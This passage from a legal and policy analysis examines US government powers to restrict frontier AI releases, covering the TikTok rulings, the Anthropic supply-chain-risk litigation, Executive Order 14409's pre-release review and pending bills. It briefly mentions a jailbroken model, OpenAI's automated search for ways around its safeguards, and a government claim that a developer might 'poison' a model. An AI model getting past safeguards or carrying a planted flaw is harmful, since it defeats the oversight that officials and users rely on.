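The 2020 attempt to ban TikTok tested both exemptions. President Trump declared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, threatened national security. The Commerce Department then listed prohibited business dealings, which would have barred app stores from offering the app and, later, other companies from hosting it. The government argued that it was regulating these dealings, not users' videos.

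On 27 September 2020 Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the download ban hours before it was due to start. He held that TikTok would probably win, because the ban would at least indirectly regulate the videos and messages that the law exempts. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the wider restrictions after three TikTok creators sued. Nichols blocked the remaining restrictions in December. President Biden withdrew the original order in 2021, so no appeals court decided the question.

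A developer could use these rulings to defend API access. A model's answers are mostly text, and cutting off foreign customers would stop information from crossing the border, just as removing TikTok from app stores would have. But the Treasury's sanctions rules for countries such as Iran limit the exemption to material that was "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A video already posted online meets that test, but a model writes its answer only after the customer asks.

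Published weights exist before anyone downloads them, which helps the developer, but a court would have to accept that a model's numerical weights are "informational materials" in the same sense as a film. The Treasury's rules also exclude some export-controlled software from that category. The TikTok cases make an IEEPA order against a model risky for the government, though they don't settle whether it would fail.

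In 2020, judges found that the president lacked the power under IEEPA to ban TikTok, which left Congress free to authorize a ban. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

### The tariff ruling and the word "regulate"

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had based tariffs on his power under the act to "regulate" imports. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that a power to regulate does not necessarily include it.

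The direct effect on AI is small. IEEPA lists "prevent" and "prohibit" alongside "regulate", and mentions licences as a way to use these powers, so an order forbidding a company to give a Chinese military laboratory access to a model would not depend on a broad reading of "regulate". It is much more doubtful that IEEPA would authorise an order charging foreign customers a fee for access.

The reasoning could matter more than the holding. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a president who claims such an extraordinary power must "identify clear congressional authorization" for it. Challengers would cite that requirement if a future president declared an AI emergency and tried to license every frontier model under IEEPA.

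### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president take over or close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. President Franklin Roosevelt used it in December 1941 to put radio under wartime control. The Institute for Law & AI includes it among its less promising options for AI, though the power can sound alarming now that so many devices use networks.

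The closure power covers radio stations and certain devices that could serve as long-range navigational aids, and a data centre is neither. A neighbouring provision covers wire communications, but only during a war or the threat of one. Even if a court read the law broadly, closing a developer's connection would cut off all its customers and products at once. The power might have some use in stopping a model that was already causing damage over a network, but it is poorly suited to deciding which models a company may release.

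### Conditions on federal contracts

The government can also refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts its conditions. This doesn't require an emergency, since any buyer can choose its suppliers. The conditions could include outside testing, security against theft of the weights, or early access for government testers. The institute ranked conditions on federal funding among the more promising tools.

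A procurement condition binds only companies that want government business, and it becomes harder to defend in court the less it relates to the purchase. In 2021 President Biden used a 1949 procurement law to require vaccination for federal contractors' employees, and several appeals courts kept the requirement blocked, though one disagreed. A rule requiring Pentagon suppliers to secure the models they sell to the Pentagon would be fairly easy to defend, but a rule forbidding them to publish the weights of any model would be more like the vaccine requirement.

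In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, to widen the use of AI. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He threatened to use the DPA and warned that the Pentagon could designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

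The formal designation came in two letters dated 3 March. One relied on section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems from tampering. The other relied on section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of a broader law on federal purchasing. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

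| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, insert malicious functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, among other things |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two to one, 25 September 2026 |
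| Free speech claim | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Did not violate due process, and any statutory error was harmless |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version.

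Lin did not believe officials really feared this. The day after the designation, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The threat to use the DPA also implied that Claude was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling its maker a danger. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

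The Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that section 4713 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority concluded that this created a risk that Anthropic would manipulate the product and deny the military some of its uses, even if the company's intentions were good.

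Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list. But under the majority's reading, almost any supplier that trains its own model and limits its use would pose a risk. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA, objects that this reading turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

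Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to do, but it is a weaker reason to find that the supplier is a security threat.

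Both rulings could still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would grant the request. The government had already appealed Lin's March preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit. For now, the designation under section 4713 stands, but not the one under section 3252.

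Neither designation restricted the release of a model, and Anthropic began selling Fable 5 during the dispute. Section 4713 protects the government's own systems, so an official who wanted to use it to stop a public release would have to explain how the release endangered those systems.

The threat of a designation could still pressure a developer. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate also covered the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, and the company had an interest in giving a high figure. But a developer facing even a fraction of that loss might prefer to delay a model when officials ask.

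### The major questions doctrine

A licensing system built on these older laws would face a challenge under the *major questions doctrine*, which holds that a plausible reading of a statute is not enough to support a power of vast importance.

The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2021 to end a national eviction ban that health officials had based on a 1944 disease-control law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected an EPA plan that relied on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. The justices were suspicious because the agency had found a sweeping new power in an old provision and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar measures.

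Licensing frontier models through the DPA would have the same weaknesses. The law dates from 1950, no president has used it to license a technology, and Congress is still considering bills to give a regulator that power. A request for safety test results from a few companies is much less likely to count as a major question, since section 705 plainly authorises demands for information.

The doctrine's reach in national security cases is unsettled. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that the doctrine should not apply to laws on foreign affairs. A president who restricted foreign access to one dangerous model would therefore have a better chance in court than one who required a licence for every release at home.

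### The 2024 judgement and what has changed

The Institute for Law & AI concluded in 2024 that existing law could not support a full licensing system, but that some laws could help with parts of the task. For example, the government could use the DPA to get information about training, and export rules to restrict chips. But stretching these laws into one system would invite serious legal challenges, and the institute thought that such an important programme should come from Congress anyway.

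The tariff ruling strengthens the legal part of that judgement, because it showed that the Supreme Court will reject a very broad reading of an emergency law even when the president says national security is at stake.

The institute's forecasts of what presidents would do have been less accurate. It thought aggressive uses of the DPA were unlikely, partly because recent administrations had hesitated to use their full powers. In 2026 officials threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, designated the company a supply chain risk and took two of its models offline with an export letter. They did so despite legal doubts, and no court gave a final ruling on either designation for nearly six months.

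The government has dropped the least controversial of these tools, the requirement under section 705 that developers report their safety tests, although no court ever ruled against it. A president could restore the requirement by executive order, as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force.

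## Review before release by agreement

Officials who have no legal power to restrict a discovery, or who doubt that their power would survive a court challenge, can still ask the people who made the discovery to hold it back. American officials have done this with cryptography, bird flu research and AI models. People sometimes agree because they share the officials' worry, but they also consider what they need from the government and what it might do if they refuse.

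### Cryptography papers

In July 1977, NSA employee Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE that cryptography papers could break export law. He wrote as a member of the society and did not mention his employer. The agency said he had acted on his own, but his letter still changed what researchers did. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Martin Hellman but advised his two graduate students not to speak, so Hellman presented their work himself that October. At MIT, the inventors of RSA had thousands of requests for their paper, which *Scientific American* had offered to its readers, but they delayed the mailing for months while lawyers looked into the law.

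In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring private researchers to get a licence before disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The same year, the secrecy orders on George Davida's and Carl Nicolai's inventions brought the NSA bad publicity. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to help reach an agreement with academics.

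The council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida, the NSA's general counsel and representatives of mathematics and computing societies. They considered a legal requirement to submit papers, but in February 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial instead:

- The NSA would tell researchers, as precisely as it could, which subjects worried it.
- Authors would send the agency papers on those subjects before publication, and it would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed.
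- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three.
- Authors and journals could publish whatever the agency or the committee advised.

Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that publication did any harm, and that restraint would slow the research needed to protect ordinary computer systems. In January 1982 Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that if they did not accept voluntary review, public anger over technology lost to the Soviet Union would probably lead to laws instead.

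Some authors sent their papers to the NSA under the scheme, while others refused or ignored it. The agency seems to have objected to few of the papers it received, but authors chose what to submit, so the agency may never have seen the most sensitive work.

The best-known objection came in 1989, after Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But the paper had already gone to reviewers, one of whom passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on Usenet. Merkle published the work at a conference the next year.

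Most mathematicians, unlike Xerox, had no contracts to protect, but research money gave the government some influence over academics too. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research. Adleman objected because he feared that the NSA would then control what he could publish.

The study group probably did more to calm the dispute than to keep anything secret. Academics held the first of the annual Crypto conferences six months after the group's report, and public research on encryption kept growing. The NSA saw some papers early, which had some value even when it could not stop their publication.

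### The bird flu papers

In 2011 laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both projects.

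The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only give advice, but *Science* and *Nature* delayed publishing the papers and asked the government to arrange for scientists with a good reason to see the full versions. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

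In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had made the risk look smaller. Fouchier explained, for example, that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. Public health officials also wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, and the government had failed to find a workable way to give the details to some scientists and not others. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

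Both papers came out by late June, so the request delayed them by about six months. The main result was already public, because Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The journals withheld the method, which is closer to model weights than to the news that a dangerous model exists.

The Dutch government, less willing to rely on advice, told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and got one. In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy of reviewing research like his while it was under way, and could cut funding as a result. This moved the decision earlier, to a point when fewer people had seen the results and the government still controlled the money.

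### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model, but the president abandoned it in May, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*).

Section 3, which the Federal Register prints in full, gave officials 60 days to set up two things, one of which was a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director uses this test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

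The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software companies on 1 September, government testers could have it from 2 August. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to these partners, although press reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not set how long the developer should then wait before selling the model to everyone, so the public could get it considerably more than 30 days after the testers do.

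Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to build the system together. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, although the department's testing office, CAISI, already evaluates frontier models. The order does not specify what happens if the testers think a model is too dangerous to release, and it contains no penalty for a company that does not participate.

The order's disclaimer about mandatory licensing covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Commerce therefore did not contradict the order's wording when, ten days later, it used export law to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. But a company that had relied on the word "voluntary" could reasonably have felt misled.

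### The unpublished framework

White House staff went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Companies had commented on a draft but could not scan or photograph the final version, so they were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

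Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's 30 days with the model, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. These officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

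Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of what customers will get. But by then the company has already spent the money and set a launch date, so any serious problem will be expensive to fix.

If Axios' sources are right, the framework excludes open models, so a developer that sells access to a powerful model gets a review, while one that plans to give away an equally powerful model may not. Officials may have had good reasons for this, since the White House wants American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones, and a developer can't easily limit who uses a model after publishing it. But having 30 days with a dangerous model is most useful to the government when the release will be permanent.

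Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. That is a good reason to classify the tests, but not to hide how long a review can take, who makes the decision or how a company can object, since none of this would help a hacker. Under the 1981 cryptography scheme, the NSA was at least expected to tell researchers what it was worried about.

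Secrecy hurts companies outside the process most. Smaller labs complained that they could not see the rules, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Even the companies involved did not get a clear definition of a new frontier model. According to one of Axios' sources, the government in effect told developers that they know when they are making one. People outside the process also did not know which partners would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

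A group of senators asked the administration in August which officials decide whether to restrict a model and which laws they would rely on. The senators also asked whether export controls would be used on foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### The GPT-5.6 request

The government tried out the process on OpenAI before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's talks with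 officials about the release began before the export order against Anthropic, but the order may well have affected their outcome.

OpenAI opened the preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described the government's role more mildly, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

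OpenAI tested Sol, the strongest version, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for ways around its safeguards. It accepted the limited release because it thought this was the best way to get permission for a wide release within weeks. However, it complained that such a process keeps the best tools from defenders as well as attackers.

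CAISI did further tests on GPT 5.6, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

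The official was legally right, because OpenAI would not have broken any licensing law by launching in June. But OpenAI kept engineers in another city to answer questions about the decision, which suggests that the decision was not entirely its own.

The request was much less disruptive than the order against Anthropic, because nobody lost a model they already depended on and OpenAI could plan for the delay. The benefit to the public is hard to judge, because neither side has published what CAISI found or what OpenAI changed as a result. Two weeks may have been enough for some of the 20 companies to find and fix flaws in their own software, but there is no count of any fixes.

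Google followed OpenAI in July, when it said that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

### Requests backed by a threat

In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described what might happen to a company that did not cooperate. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, where he is responsible for relations with the labs. Asked in an interview whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that he also mentioned other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarised the interview as a vow to use such powers to check the companies' behaviour.

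Michael gave the example of Anthropic, which he said had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic denies that it refused to fix the problem. The disagreement matters less to other developers than Michael's use of the story as a warning, since he is the official in charge of relations with them.

He also cited the old limits on exporting encryption. They are a better precedent than he may have intended, because the key recovery rules of 1996 also used export licences to get cooperation that the government could not easily order. Those terms were in published regulations, though, so a company could read them before deciding whether to cooperate.

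Threats of this kind can be illegal when the government uses them to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but distributors stopped selling the listed titles, and police officers visited to check. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

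An AI developer would struggle to use this argument. It would first have to convince a court that releasing a model is speech. It would then have to show that a particular request carried a threat, and the evidence might consist of phone calls and a meeting where nobody could take pictures. Michael's interview would help, but he spoke in general terms, months after the GPT-5.6 request. The developer would also have to sue the officials who will review its next model.

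### Licensing without a statute, and the case for speed

The Center for American Progress argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that this amounts to licensing. It worries in particular that a president could show favouritism, for example by secretly approving the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one as a trusted partner before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting through that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under an unpublished framework the public might not find out if it did.

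The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review.

Just Security predicted in June that the courts would immediately block any permit system without plausible statutory backing. That may be legally correct, but a court can act only if someone brings a case, so an informal system can last a long time if every company with a strong claim prefers to negotiate.

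One advantage of an informal process is that it can keep pace with the technology. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and answers them, which often takes a year or more. By then an open-weight model might have caught up with the closed model that worried officials. Agreements can also change with each release, as developers find new kinds of attack and new safeguards. Mark and Scher take the problem of speed seriously but would solve it through legislation that exempts regulators of dangerous models from some of the usual administrative procedure.

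Flexibility has both helped and hurt companies. OpenAI released its model in 13 days, faster than most licensing systems could have managed, but on 26 June it did not know how long it would have to wait. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that nobody has defined when the 30-day period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when the period ends. It proposes a maximum period, after which the company may release the model by default. This resembles the deadline that the Supreme Court required for film licensing in *Freedman*, and the government could adopt it immediately without slowing reviews.

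"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the government treated the strongest closed models in June and July 2026. The term fits open-weight models poorly, since the framework does not cover them. Its accuracy would be much easier to judge if a company released a closed model over officials' objections and the government had to choose between using a legal power and letting the release stand.

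### Proposals to replace it

Members of Congress proposed a review agency well before the current dispute. In December 2024 five senators introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, 2024), but that Congress ended about two weeks later. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

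The bills of 2026 differ mostly in who can stop a model and how much they have to prove.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | In certain emergencies | Introduced in July |
| FRONTIER Act | New Commerce regulator | If the model is dangerous | Revised version before the House |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | By withholding approval before release | Announced on 3 December |
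| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| Senate leaders' draft | Federal government | Not public | Under negotiation when last reported |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | If there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October, with changes promised |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, deals with models that are already running. It would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That would work for models accessed through an API, but a company can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

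The FRONTIER Act has been the main House bill since July. Under the July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a model's safety depends on whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree widely about that comparison, because it weighs a model's everyday usefulness against a small chance of disaster. Companies that broke the July version's rules could face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards.

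Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills that would create a Commerce regulator. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, not just before it went on sale. This matters because a company can already do a great deal with an unreleased model, and thieves can steal it. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the other provisions would take effect only after a long wait. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

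The MONITOR Act, which would create a full licensing regime, would come closest to writing the current practice into law. It would make the approval official, whereas OpenAI received no official approval in July.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on it, and that some thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious frontier AI bills under consideration on 4 December, so the talks had probably not produced a bill by then.

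### Anthropic's draft and the burden of proof

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for a power to block dangerous models. The company's detailed framework, Anthropic (2026), would have developers test for four kinds of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. It also says that following federal rules should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

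The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more cautious about government power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

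Requiring the government to go to court first would offer real protection against the favouritism that worries the Center for American Progress. It could also be quick. In the *Progressive* case, the government got a temporary order the day after it sued, though the magazine had already shown officials the article. A court can do little about an open-weight model that the developer publishes on the day it announces it, so the rule would also need to require advance notice.

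The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be extremely dangerous for years without any particular attack being imminent, and the government might learn of an attack only after it happened. The word makes more sense for a model that is attacking computers now. The standard is close to the one courts apply to a classic prior restraint, so the bill would give a developer roughly the protection it would have if model weights were fully protected speech. The courts have not decided whether weights have that status.

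Under this standard, the government would probably have failed to keep Fable 5 offline in June, based on the evidence now public. Whether that counts for or against the draft depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. A hearing before a judge would have settled more than the phone calls did, because the government could have shown the judge the NSA's evidence in private and Anthropic could have presented its tests of weaker models.

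A lower standard of proof for a short suspension and a higher one for a long ban would suit this kind of dispute better. Officials might suspend a release for ten days by showing a reasonable basis for concern, but would then have to prove the danger to a judge to block it for longer. The government could act quickly while the facts were unclear, but could not keep a model off the market just by not finishing its review.

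The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will have to start again.
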